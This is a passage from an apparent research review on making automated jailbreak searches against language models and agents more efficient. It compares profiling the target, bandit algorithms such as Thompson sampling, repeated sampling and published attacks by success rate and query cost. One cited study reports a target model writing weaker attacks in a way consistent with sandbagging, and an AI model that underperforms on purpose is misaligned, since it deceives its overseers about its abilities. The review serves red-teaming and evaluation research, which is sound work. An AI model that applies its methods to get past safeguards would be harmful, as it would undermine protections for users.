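MIND sends no separate probes, so it has no extra queries to make up for once the search starts. It can build its profile from ordinary failures because image generators fail in visibly different ways. A written refusal points to a text filter, a black or blurred image points to an output filter, and a harmless version of the requested picture points to the model itself. Many language models give near-identical refusals, which reveal much less. As published, MIND's algorithm starts a new profile for each request, so it can save queries only within that request.

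### Gains over the same search without a profile

Each study compares its attack with a version that lacks the profile.

| Profile | Target | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name (Choi and colleagues) | Language models | No clear gain | – |
| Scores on four weaknesses (Xu and colleagues) | Eight AI agents | 86.3% | 81.8% |
| Five personality traits (Liu and Lin) | Language models given set personas | About 88% | About 53% |
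| Running belief about defences (Yang and colleagues) | One image generator | 97.9% | 83.2% |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because the targets and definitions of success differ. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it more than doubles the number of steps the agent takes. Each method had 20 episodes per task, with up to three attempts per episode.

With the profile, LoopTrap's first success came 1.7 episodes earlier on average. If an episode takes at least one agent run, the savings make up for the eight profiling runs after about five tasks. Eight runs are negligible in a test of 60 tasks, so the case for profiling depends on whether it reliably helps.

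The version with a profile did better on seven of the eight agents. The gain was largest on Kimi K2 Thinking, at 11.5 points, while on GLM-5 the version without a profile did better by 5.2 points. In the earlier 24,000-run study, Kimi's scores on the four weaknesses ranged from 0.22 to 0.84, whereas GLM-5's were all between 0.40 and 0.55. Across the eight agents, the gap between an agent's highest and lowest score correlates with its gain at about 0.76. This fits the break-even calculation, which implies that a profile should help most where the weaknesses are uneven. But eight agents is a small sample, and the paper reports some scores inconsistently. For example, it gives Kimi's highest score as 0.84 in a table and 0.98 in the text.

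Xu and colleagues also tried a version that always used the strategy with the highest starting preference. It succeeded about 80% of the time, 6.1 points below the full method and slightly worse than having no profile at all. They found that this version settled on one strategy within a few episodes and missed alternatives on tasks where that strategy didn't work. A tester should therefore treat a profile as a hint, as in the example where splitting the queries worked better than relying on the named family.

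The 4.5-point average gain can't be attributed to the starting preferences alone. LoopTrap also gives the profile to the model that writes the attacks and uses it to choose which candidate attack to send, and the version without a profile lacks all three. Xu and colleagues also tested LoopTrap on the same eight agents and 60 tasks they had used to identify the weaknesses, so their results don't show how well the profile would work on an unfamiliar agent.

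The comparisons with simpler attacks have a different problem. Reportedly, using the single best strategy for each agent succeeded on 71.7% of tasks from the first episode onwards, while rotating through all ten strategies succeeded on only 57% after 20 episodes. But the rotation uses the best strategy twice in 20 episodes, so its total should be at least about as high. Either the two figures count success differently or one of them is wrong.

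Liu and Lin's gap of 35 points is much larger, but they measured it on models they had instructed to adopt one of three personas, such as a sycophant or an anxious perfectionist. The instructions gave the models strong traits that the probes could detect. This reasonably tests whether the probes and the lookup table work together, but it doesn't show that models without such instructions differ enough for the profile to matter.

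The version without profiling was also a weak baseline. It used random or fixed manipulation strategies and succeeded about 53% of the time. PAP, an existing attack that uses ordinary persuasion and no profiling, averaged between 77% and 89% on the same three personas, depending on the model. The full method's advantage over PAP is only 4 to 9 percentage points.

Liu and Lin compared their method with four attacks that use no profile, on five models without set personas. Their method had the highest success rate on every model. They report averages of 88.1% for their method and 87.4% for PAP, but the individual results in the same table average 89.9% and 85.7%, a gap of about 4 points. PAIR averaged 55%. The comparison doesn't include a version of their method without profiling, so the 4-point gap could equally come from the method's planned, multi-turn conversations.

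Yang and colleagues ran their ablation on SDXL, an open image generator, with 95 requests for sexual content. Removing the running belief raised the average number of queries from 14.3 to 25.0. When they kept the belief but replaced the judge's detailed feedback with success-or-failure signals, success fell to 84.2% and queries rose to 23.4, nearly as many as without the belief. The running belief and the detailed feedback were apparently of little use without each other.

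This is good evidence for keeping track of what failures reveal, but weaker evidence for profiling before the search, because MIND builds its profile during the search. That makes it closer to methods such as *Red-Bandit* (2025), which learns which attack styles work on the target as it searches. The ablation also covers only one target, so it can't show that different targets need different profiles.

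Telling attacker models only the target's name did little to increase their success. Choi and colleagues call the overall increase "insignificant" and suggest that the targets were too well defended for the name to help. Attacker models that were better at tailoring answers to a known judge also tended to gain more from knowing the target, with a correlation of 0.394. With around ten models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a quarter of the time.

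Names were more useful in a cooperative task, where one model explained mathematics problems to another. Telling the explaining model which model it was helping raised the weaker models' accuracy by up to 10%. So attacker models can use a name, but it may be easier to know roughly how capable a model is than what it will refuse.

### Whether RedEvoAgent's profile describes the target

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RedEvoAgent* that their attacker agent, which chooses among seven jailbreak tools, performed 16.3 points worse without a profile of each tool's average success. They build the profile before the search by running each tool by itself on 80 training requests. A language model combines the profile with records of earlier attacks to write a short guide, which the agent reads before each new request. The targets are models running inside a harness, the software that lets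 a model edit files and run commands. The harness is either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

Against the model MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code, the full system succeeded on 93.2% of test requests. When the guide's writer didn't have the profile, success fell to 76.9%, about the same as with no guide (77.5%). With the profile but without the records of earlier attacks, the success rate was 85.0%. The records helped only when the writer also had the profile. The target carried out 72.5% of the requests without any jailbreak, so it was not especially resistant.

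Each number in the profile depends on both a tool and a target, so an attacker can learn about a particular target from the ranking of tools only if that ranking differs between targets. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the top of the ranking barely changes. On AgentHarm, their second benchmark, the same tool came first in four of the five combinations of model and harness and was one point behind the leader in the fifth. In the setting where they removed the profile, that tool alone succeeded on 91.8% of requests, 1.4 points below the full system.

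So most of the 16.3 points could come from knowing that this tool is generally the best one. A tester could learn that from any of the targets, or from the published results, and start every search with that tool. The guide also helped in a different harness. When Zhang and colleagues reused the Claude Code guide against the same model in Codex, success was 90.5%, compared with 80.8% for no guide and 92.8% for a guide written for Codex, so the reused guide gave about four-fifths of the gain. Some of that gain could still come from knowledge of MiniMax-M2.5, since the model didn't change.

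The ablation compares the target's own profile only with no profile, so it doesn't show whether the profile contains knowledge of the target or mostly general knowledge about the tools. Testing the attacker agent with a ranking borrowed from a different model would separate these explanations. If the agent still succeeded about 93% of the time, the profile would contain mostly general knowledge. If success fell to about 77%, it would contain knowledge of the target.

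Profiling also took 560 attack runs (seven tools on 80 requests), or two for each of the 280 test requests. With the guide, the attacker agent used 1.8 tool calls per test request, compared with 3.0 without it. That saved 336 calls over the whole test, fewer than the profiling required. The higher success rate may well justify the extra runs, but the figures for tool calls per request don't include them.

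### Profiles built from refusals

A direct test of refusal profiling would send a language model probes it might refuse, use the pattern of refusals to choose where the search starts, and compare the results with the same search run from a neutral start, using the same total number of queries. None of these five studies does this. Liu and Lin come closest in setting because they profile language models before trying to jailbreak them, but they measure personality rather than refusals. Yang and colleagues learn from refusals, but they work with an image generator and learn only during the search.

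LoopTrap comes closest in design. It has a short profile, a stated rule for turning scores into preferences, a fixed budget and a comparison version that lacks only the profile. Its average gain of 4.5 points is probably the best available guide to how much a short profile adds to a search that already adapts. But it concerns agents that fail to stop working, and a trivial question may reveal an agent's tendency to keep checking its work much more easily than it reveals a language model's weakness to one family of jailbreaks.

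## The case for learning about the target during the search

Profiling the target uses queries before the first attack. The opposing view is that a search needs no separate profiling phase, because every attack also measures the target. The tester learns a little from each failure and more from each success, and a success also counts towards the result, which a probe's answer doesn't. On this view, the tester should start attacking at once, record which attack families work, and use those more often.

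Gohil's JCB does a crude version of this by raising the weight of prompts that have worked. Statisticians have studied the general problem since the 1930s, and their methods can be used to decide how much to trust an early success and how long to keep trying the alternatives.

### The multi-armed bandit

In a jailbreak search, choosing which attack family to try next is a multi-armed bandit problem. In the standard example, a gambler chooses among several slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Each play either pays or doesn't, and the gambler learns only about the machine just played. In the search, the machines are attack families, a play is one query, and the reward is 1 if the judge accepts the reply and 0 if it doesn't.

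The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) against trying the others in case one is better (exploration). A search needs both, because with exploitation alone it can settle on a mediocre family after one lucky success, and with exploration alone it never uses what it has learned.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is one of the simplest ways to balance the two. The search keeps two numbers for each family k, α_k and β_k, which both start at 1. After a query from family k with reward r, it updates them:

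α_k ← α_k + r

β_k ← β_k + (1 − r)

So α_k is one more than the family's number of successes, and β_k is one more than its number of failures. The family's estimated success rate is α_k / (α_k + β_k). The two numbers define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is. Starting both at 1 gives a uniform prior, so every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. Before each query, the search draws one random value from each family's distribution and uses the family with the highest draw.

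Suppose the search has tried eight families 10 times each. One has succeeded three times and the other seven never have. The successful family's estimated success rate is 4/12, or 0.33, and each of the others has 1/12, or 0.08. The others keep a nonzero estimate because ten failures are only weak evidence that a family never works, since one that succeeds 5% of the time would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. For its next query, Thompson sampling picks the successful family about 79% of the time and each of the others about 3%. If the others keep failing, their share shrinks further.

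### What exploring costs

Trying eight families 10 times each takes 80 queries. A tester with 100 requests and 20 queries for each has 2,000 queries in total, so this exploration uses 4% of the budget. It would use 40% with 10 requests and the whole budget with four. Learning about the target early therefore matters most when there are few requests.

The 4% is a share of the queries available, and a search that stops at the first success uses far fewer. If the best family succeeds 30% of the time, a request takes just over three queries on average once the search has found that family, so 100 requests would take about 330. The 80 exploratory queries equal about a quarter of that total, but ten of them go to the best family anyway, so exploring adds about 70 queries, or less than one per request. A profile made in advance would do better only if it saved more queries than its own probes used.

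Trying each family ten times is also fairly reliable. In the previous section's example, where the right family succeeds on 30% of queries and the others on 2%, it identifies the right one about 90% of the time. When it picks the wrong one, the search can correct the mistake because it keeps measuring, whereas a tester who relies entirely on a fixed profile can't.

Bandit methods also have mathematical guarantees, though these are loose. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) bounds Thompson sampling's regret, which is the number of successes it loses compared with using the best option throughout. With K options and T queries, regret is at most an unspecified constant times √(K T ln T). If that constant is 1, the bound for eight families and 2,000 queries is about 350 lost successes. For a single request with 20 queries, it is about 22, which is more than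 the number of queries and so guarantees nothing.

### Choosing among 70 known jailbreaks

Shukla and colleagues tested several bandit methods on 15 open-weight models, with 70 published jailbreaks as the options. Each method first tried one jailbreak on each of 9,036 training requests. The researchers then froze the method's learned preferences and used them to choose jailbreaks for 1,239 test requests, with one query per request. Thompson sampling's success rate on the test requests was 37 percentage points higher than that of random choice. EXP3, a more cautious method that doesn't assume success rates stay fixed, beat random choice by 27 points.

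Learning about the target during the search mattered most when the jailbreak with the best average success rate failed. That jailbreak succeeded on 73% of requests across the 15 models, but on only 6% against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Thompson sampling reached 49% on that model because it found jailbreaks that few testers would have tried first.

The comparison behind the 37-point gain gave random choice fewer queries. Exploration took 7.3 queries for every test request, while random choice had only one query per request in total. Extra tries can themselves raise success. When Shukla and colleagues let the trained methods try five different jailbreaks on each test request, average success rose as high as 97%. They don't compare one try by a trained method with eight random tries, which would use roughly the same number of queries. Exploration would add few queries per request if the tester reused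 the preferences on many more requests.

The exploration phase also comes before the attacks that count, so it resembles profiling, with real attacks as the probes. In a further test without this phase, the bandits had to learn on the 1,239 test requests themselves. Success fell significantly for every method that received only one result per request. With 70 jailbreaks to choose from, each gets fewer than 18 tries on average over the whole test, and far fewer early on. One method kept its performance, but it received the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every request, which would take about 87,000 queries. Learning only during the search works better with eight options than with 70.

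The study better supports the idea that a target's pattern holds from one request to the next. Shukla and colleagues used requests from six domains, such as finance and healthcare. When they explored on five domains and tested on the sixth, average success changed by at most about 6 points. In this test, the three methods that also used the text of each request averaged between 47% and 70%, while Thompson sampling, which ignored the text, averaged 85%. The reason is unclear. The text may be a weak predictor of which jailbreak will work, or the methods may have used a poor numerical summary of it.

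A simpler alternative to a bandit is a fixed trial, in which the tester runs all 70 jailbreaks on the same 129 requests and from then on uses only the one that succeeded most often. This takes as many queries as the bandit's exploration. Shukla and colleagues searched for an ordering of the requests that would make the trial choose badly, and found one on which it chose a jailbreak that succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. If the tester picked the 129 requests at random, the trial would almost never choose a jailbreak that bad, so it compares better with the bandit than this result suggests.

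### Preferences learned on other models

Shukla and colleagues also tested whether preferences learned on one model work on another. Against Google's Gemma 3 27B, EXP3 succeeded on 89% of requests after exploring on that same model, 87% after exploring on the smaller Gemma 3 12B, and 88% after exploring on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

So nearly everything the bandit learned on Gemma 3 27B was general knowledge about which jailbreaks work. A tester with preferences from another model would have had little reason to explore on Gemma, before or during the search. The gpt-oss-20b result suggests that other targets are different, since preferences that favoured the most successful jailbreak overall would do badly on that model.

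In a small trial on xAI's Grok, a search using preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21% of requests. There is no figure for preferences learned on Grok itself, so the result could mean either that the preferences transferred poorly or that Grok was hard to jailbreak.

### Running statistics in an evolving search

The 70 jailbreaks were fixed texts, which suits a bandit algorithm. But many searches generate new prompts, so a strategy's success rate depends on the prompt it starts from and changes during the search.

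Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, use a bandit inside a search of this kind. For each request, a language model rewrites and combines a population of 24 prompts over many generations. The bandit chooses the strategy for each rewrite from a library that has grown to 58. Strategy s gets the score

w(s) = 0.4 × p(s) × (1 + c(s)) + 0.4 × m(s) + 0.2 × √(ln N / n_s)

Here p(s) is the success rate estimated from a Beta distribution, c(s) is the average quality of the prompts that the strategy produced, and m(s) is how closely the strategy matches an analysis of recent failures. The last term, like the one in LoopTrap's formula, is a bonus for rarely used strategies. N is the total number of times all strategies have been used, and n_s is the number of times this one has.

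To test whether the scores helped, Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced them with random choice on 50 requests. Success fell from 100% to 88% on GPT-4o mini, a difference of six requests, and from 98% to 90% on Llama 3.3 70B, a difference of four. Each version was run only once, and neither difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The random version also lacked the failure analysis in m(s), so the running statistics may account for only part of each drop.

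The scores didn't make the search faster, either. Both versions solved the easier requests at about the same rate, and the version with scores then solved a few more of the hard ones. That gain is useful, but it doesn't show that running statistics save queries.

Across 211 requests with complete records, the search used a median of 24 target queries, which is the size of the first generation. It therefore succeeded on more than half of the requests before it had revised anything in response to the target. In most runs, though, up to eight of the first 24 prompts were adapted from attacks that had succeeded on earlier requests, and the strategy statistics carried over from one model to the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't run these tests from a cold start, so it isn't clear how much that stored knowledge helped.

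They also list the five most effective strategies for each family of models. The lists for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models share only one strategy, which looks like evidence that a target-specific record is worth keeping. But they describe the ranking as a success rate in one place and a number of successes in another, and they didn't keep the raw counts. If it is a number of successes, the lists partly reflect how often the search used each strategy, because a bandit uses a strategy more after an early success. A strategy that succeeded early by chance would then collect more successes later.

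### Learning what to try after a failure

A tester can also learn about order. Qi, Shao and colleagues, in *MAJIC*, keep a table in which the entry M_ij is the preference for strategy j after strategy i has failed. They call it a transition matrix. They fill it in first by running the strategies on 50 requests against a stand-in model, Llama 3 8B, and then change it after each attempt on the real target:

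new M_ij = M_ij + a × [ r + g × max_k M_jk − M_ij ]

The reward r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a sets how fast the table changes, and g sets how much weight the best option after strategy j gets. Suppose a is 0.1, g is 0.5, M_ij is 0.20 and the best option after j has a preference of 0.30. A success raises M_ij to 0.295, while a failure lowers it to 0.195. With these values, a run of failures leaves the table close to its initial values from the stand-in model.

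The method beat simpler ways of choosing strategies. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 95.7% of requests with an average of 13.1 queries. Choosing the same strategies at random succeeded on 65.2% with an average of 33.4 queries, and using them in a fixed order succeeded on 68.5% with an average of 31.6.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from learning about GPT-4o, because the two simpler versions lacked both the starting table and the updates, and Qi and colleagues report no version that lacked only one. The starting table contains no knowledge of the target, since it comes entirely from Llama 3 8B. If it accounts for most of the gain, MAJIC is better evidence for general knowledge about jailbreaks than for learning during the search. The averages exclude queries to the stand-in model, consistent with He and colleagues' rule of counting only calls to the target.

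### Getting more from each failure

A search that stops at its first success has only failed attempts to learn from while it works on a request. Any successes it records can help only with later requests. To learn within a request, it has to use information in the failed replies beyond the fact that they failed.

The method in *Diagnose Before You Refine* uses graded scores for the target's replies to guide the search. Six conversations run in parallel, each with its own strategy. When a conversation's score improves and the target is engaging, the method works on the reply's specificity or completeness, whichever is weaker. Otherwise, the conversation switches to a strategy it hasn't tried. Once it has tried them all, it restarts from the best point that any conversation has reached. Despite the word "bandit" in its name, the method keeps no estimate of each strategy's success rate, and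 the paper describes nothing that carries over to the next request.

It averaged 89.8% success within 10 target queries across five open models and two sets of requests, compared with 79.8% for TAP. On three closed models, it averaged 54.3% and TAP averaged 48.0%. On the hardest of these, Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded on 19% of requests and TAP on 15%.

The results at smaller budgets suggest that little of this lead comes from feedback. If the six conversations take turns, the first six queries are all opening prompts, written before the target's replies could influence them. After five queries, the method led its strongest rival by 12, 13 and 14 points on three of the open models. After ten, the leads on those models were 10, 18 and 5 points, so on average they hadn't grown. The early lead must come from something else, such as a better choice of opening strategies or a better judge. The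 judge matters because it chooses the one prompt per request that the method submits for final scoring.

REPRO also tries to learn from failures by sorting refusals into six types and picking strategies suited to each. Of these methods, it comes closest to building a refusal profile during the search. In the only test that isolated this analysis, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that removing it made little difference. Success stayed at 100% on GPT-4o mini and fell by two requests out of 50 on Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest that 100 generations were too few for the analysis to help with the hardest requests.

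The best evidence that failed attempts are informative comes from asking the target to explain them. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces, where an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful task. After each failed attempt, a critic explained what had gone wrong, and an attacker model used the explanation to write the next attempt. The critic was either a separate copy of the model that read a record of the attempt, or the target itself, in the same session.

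Overall success rose from 57.3% to 63.2% when the target acted as its own critic, probably because the session still contained details that the outside critic didn't see. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from the session before asking for the explanation, success fell by 6 to 17 points. The target also had an advantage of 5 to 11 points as its own critic on a newer model, GPT-5.5.

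The target was much worse at writing the next attack. When it had to turn its own explanation into a new attempt, overall success fell to 46.2%, and the share of tasks on which it refused rose from 14% to 48%. Refusals don't explain the whole drop. With one agent framework, GPT-5.1 refused on only 3.6% of tasks but wrote much less effective attacks. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but don't claim to know the cause. A tester can use the target to diagnose failures but would do better to have another model write the attacks.

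Each explanation requires another call to the target, so under He and colleagues' counting rules a failed attempt with a diagnosis counts as two queries. With a fixed query budget, the tester would get about half as many attempts. Kang and colleagues don't report how many attempts each version had, so it isn't clear whether the 5.9-point gain would remain with equal query budgets. Their detailed results also contain an error. The direct-attack figures are identical for the telecom and workflow domains, although the summary gives the two domains very different gains. The overall ordering appears in enough separate comparisons to be credible, but the figures for individual domains aren't reliable.

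### When almost every attempt fails

Supporters of profiling reply, with good reason, that when almost every early attempt fails, there is almost nothing to learn from. If the best of the eight families succeeds on 2% of queries and the others never succeed, there is an 82% chance that every attempt will have failed after 10 tries per family, or 80 queries in total. All eight families then have the same estimated success rate of 0.08, so Thompson sampling chooses among them at random, just as it did at the start.

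If the search takes the families in turn, it needs about 400 queries on average, or 20 whole requests, to get its first success. At a success rate of 0.2% it would need about 4,000, twice the budget for the entire test. The bandit therefore learns quickly on weak targets, where the tester needs the least help, and slowly on strong ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a search against robust models can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so they add a graded score, but graded scores can't separate refusals that are all alike.

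Probes can avoid this problem because they don't have to succeed as attacks. The tester can choose questions that the target answers about half the time, so that each response carries up to 1 bit of information, compared with 0.14 bits for the outcome of an attack that succeeds 2% of the time. Probes are more useful than attacks only if the target's responses to them predict which attack family will work, and the studies of profiling provide little direct evidence that refusals do.

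A bandit can get some of the same benefit by starting with the easier requests in the test. Early successes shift its preferences toward the family that worked, which helps if that family also works on the harder requests. Burzyński and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an attacker model on easy and hard requests together. But a tester with only a few hard requests has no easy ones to start with.

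The tester can also combine the two approaches by treating the profile as a set of imaginary tries. Before sending any search queries, the search updates its uniform prior as if the family named by the profile had succeeded in three of ten tries and every other family had failed in all ten. It then starts where the earlier example stood after 80 queries, having used only the queries needed for the probes. If the profile is wrong and the named family never works, its estimated rate falls to the level of the others after 36 failures. With fewer imaginary tries, a wrong profile would take fewer queries to correct, but a right one would be less useful, so the tester has to decide how far to trust the profile before the search has tested it.

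## The case that knowledge of the target is unnecessary

Profiling and learning during the search both assume that it helps to know something about the target. This assumption could be wrong for three reasons. Repeated sampling may succeed against any target if the tester keeps going. Some attacks may work on nearly every model, so the tester can use them without studying the target first. Or models may refuse in such similar ways that a tester can study one model privately and use the results to attack another.

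### Repeated sampling

If every request has even a small chance of success on each try, a method like Best-of-N will succeed against any target given enough tries. Knowledge of the target can then reduce the number of queries needed without changing the final outcome.

Hughes and colleagues found that success rises with the number of samples N in a fairly predictable way, roughly following a power law:

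−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The exponent b was similar for many of the tested models, but the coefficient a varied widely. This suggests that targets differ mainly in how many samples it takes to jailbreak them. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 samples imply that b is about 0.28. A model with the same b and twice the a would need about 12 times as many samples to reach the same success rate.

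For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula predicts 90% success at about 220,000 samples per request and 95% at about 3 million. These predictions are rough because both budgets are far beyond the data. Hughes and colleagues made a shorter extrapolation, using the first 1,000 samples to predict success at 10,000. Their predictions for text prompts were off by 4.4 points on average and tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

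The chance of failing on all N independent tries at a single request falls exponentially with N, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average over many requests follows a power law if enough of them have a very small chance of success per try.

Feng and colleagues use this idea to predict large budgets from small ones. They run n tries per request, estimate α, which describes how common the very hard requests are, and then calculate

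1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If half the requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% remain after 1,000 tries and 5% after about 32,000. If α is 0.2, reaching 5% takes 10 million tries. A smaller α therefore means slower progress, although one passage in the paper states the opposite.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which extrapolated each request's observed success rate separately, was off by an average of 12.04 points. It does badly because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 tries will never succeed.

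*Escaping Alignment* gives a more optimistic picture of sampling than either formula. In its experiments on open-weight models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred, so the share of unbroken requests fell faster and faster. A model with a rising exponent, fitted to at most 100 changes per request, predicted to within a factor of about 1.2 the share still unbroken at up to 10,000 changes. The Beta model that Feng and colleagues use was off by a factor of 1.7 on one target and nearly 2 on another.

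These models were small, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box tester can't do. The paper reports that ordinary text changes behave similarly.

Judging errors are a more serious problem for large budgets. In a human audit for *Escaping Alignment*, only 14% of the replies that one automated judge had flagged as successes were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The stricter judge flagged 0.3% of all replies, so it wrongly flagged roughly one reply in 1,600. If those errors were spread evenly, almost every request would have at least one false success within 10,000 tries. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by checking every flagged reply by hand, which is impractical for most testers. Any claim that sampling eventually succeeds on every request therefore depends on the judge's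 accuracy.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that a large part of the gain from repeated sampling came in moving from small to moderate numbers of samples, with little further gain from larger numbers. A tester who can't run 10,000 queries per request needs a better prompt to start from. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another published jailbreak, the number of samples needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

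### Eleven attacks with the same budget

If one attack works on nearly every model, the tester can start with it. The best test of this idea is the *Fair ASR* comparison by He and colleagues, which ran 11 attacks on five targets, using 200 HarmBench requests and at most 100 queries per request. Three attacks are fixed sets of five or eight templates, one is Best-of-N, and seven use an attacker model (in the main results, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B). Meta's Llama Guard 4 model judged the replies.

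| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | At most 8 |
| CipherChat | 84.5% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 96.0% | At most 5 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 40.3 |
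| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 89.5% | 38.5% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzz | 78.5% | 82.5% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception | 56.5% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% | At most 8 |

ReNeLLM had the highest success rate on all five targets, so profiling them would not have changed which attack to choose. Even perfect knowledge of each target could have raised ReNeLLM's average success rate by at most 1.3 points and saved at most 2.9 queries per request.

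The result doesn't depend entirely on ReNeLLM. If ReNeLLM is excluded, the best attack differs from target to target, and a tester who always knew which one to use would succeed on an average of 93.1% of requests across the five targets. A tester who always used CodeAttack would succeed on 90.7%, about 2.4 percentage points less, with no more than eight queries per request.

Most of the other attacks varied sharply between targets. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 98.0% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B and none against gpt-oss-120b, though the zero depended partly on the attacker model and the set of requests. Success on gpt-oss-120b rose to 22% when He and colleagues replaced the attacker model with Mistral-7B, and it was 47% with the original attacker model on a different set of requests. They suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo did badly on the gpt-oss models because it chooses strategies based on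 the target's replies, and those models' refusals are highly uniform.

The ranking of attacks also depended on the query budget. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded more often than Best-of-N at 5 queries (60.5% to 43.5%) but less often at 100 (91.5% to 96.0%). On a second set of 100 requests, from JailbreakBench, their average success rates across the five targets were level at 30 queries. ReNeLLM had the highest success rate at every budget among the ranked attacks, which exclude fixed templates, but it succeeded on only 40.4% of these requests with a single query. A profile could therefore still help a tester who can make only one or two queries.

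The budget doesn't include calls to the attacker model, and ReNeLLM makes many of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 60% success with one target query and about 17 attacker calls per request, while PAIR needed 13 target queries but only about 7 attacker calls. The extra attacker calls hardly matter to a tester who runs a small attacker model on their own machine, but they would matter to someone who pays for a large model. Neither count includes calls to the safety classifier that ReNeLLM uses to check its prompts before sending them.

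He and colleagues also ran some attacks differently from usual. For example, they gave PAIR one conversation of up to 100 steps instead of its usual 30 short ones, which may have made it less effective. When they resampled the requests, the overall pattern of results was stable for two of the targets. They didn't rerun the attacks, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Newer targets

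He and colleagues also tested several attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests with 20 queries per request. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only those with the top score counted as successes. The tests included ReCode, their own attack, which combines components of earlier ones.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
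| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| ReCode without one component | 49% | 70% | 57% |

ReNeLLM no longer wins on every model. TAP beats it on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but loses heavily on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester would average about 35% by using either method on every target, and 49% by using the better one on each. This 14-point gain from knowing the target is much larger than any gain available on the five older models.

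The change came mainly from the different targets, not from the smaller budget or stricter judge. He and colleagues ran the same test on the two gpt-oss models, and ReNeLLM still did better there than the other existing attacks. The judge seems to have had only a modest effect. CodeAttack sends the same templates every time, and its success rate on the gpt-oss models was only 3 and 6 points lower under the new judge.

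With ReCode included, most of the gain disappears, because ReCode does better than every earlier attack on all three models, although its 3-point lead over TAP on Claude Sonnet 4.6 amounts to three requests. Removing one component from ReCode improved its results on Claude but worsened them on the other two models, so using the better version on each target would raise average success from 70.3% to 74.0%. With only 100 requests, some of that increase could be due to chance.

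So the value of knowing the target depends on which attacks the tester has. It helped ReNeLLM and TAP a lot on the newer models, but added a few points at most to ReCode. A tester can't be sure in advance that their best attack is strong enough to make a profile redundant, but a published comparison like this one would give them a fair idea.

### Success on the first query

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* that their general attack, UniAttack, needs between 1.01 and 2.81 queries per success, depending on the target. It prepares a library of templates in advance, then sends a single prompt for each request without revising it.

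These figures are the reciprocals of the success rates. UniAttack succeeded on 35.57% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1 divided by 0.3557 is 2.81. That number doesn't mean a tester can expect any given request to succeed by the third query, since 64% of the requests failed. It also excludes the queries Wang and colleagues used to build and test the templates.

UniAttack's success rates are still impressive, averaging 87% across eight models with safeguards and exceeding 85% on all but Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, most of the targets are old, and it is unclear how general the templates are. One part of the paper describes pilot attacks on DeepSeek and Llama 3, which would mean the templates were not tailored to the other targets. But the overview describes starting with a given target and studying its responses. If Wang and colleagues built templates separately for each target, UniAttack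 includes a form of profiling, and its results support the case for knowing the target.

The comparison with PAIR is also unfair. Wang and colleagues let PAIR revise its prompt for 20 rounds but scored only the final prompt, so a success in an earlier round may not have counted. With this scoring, PAIR succeeded on 2.11% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen and colleagues counted a success on any of 20 queries and reported 20.5% for PAIR on the same model, though they used different requests and a different judge.

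### Early successes against Fable and Opus

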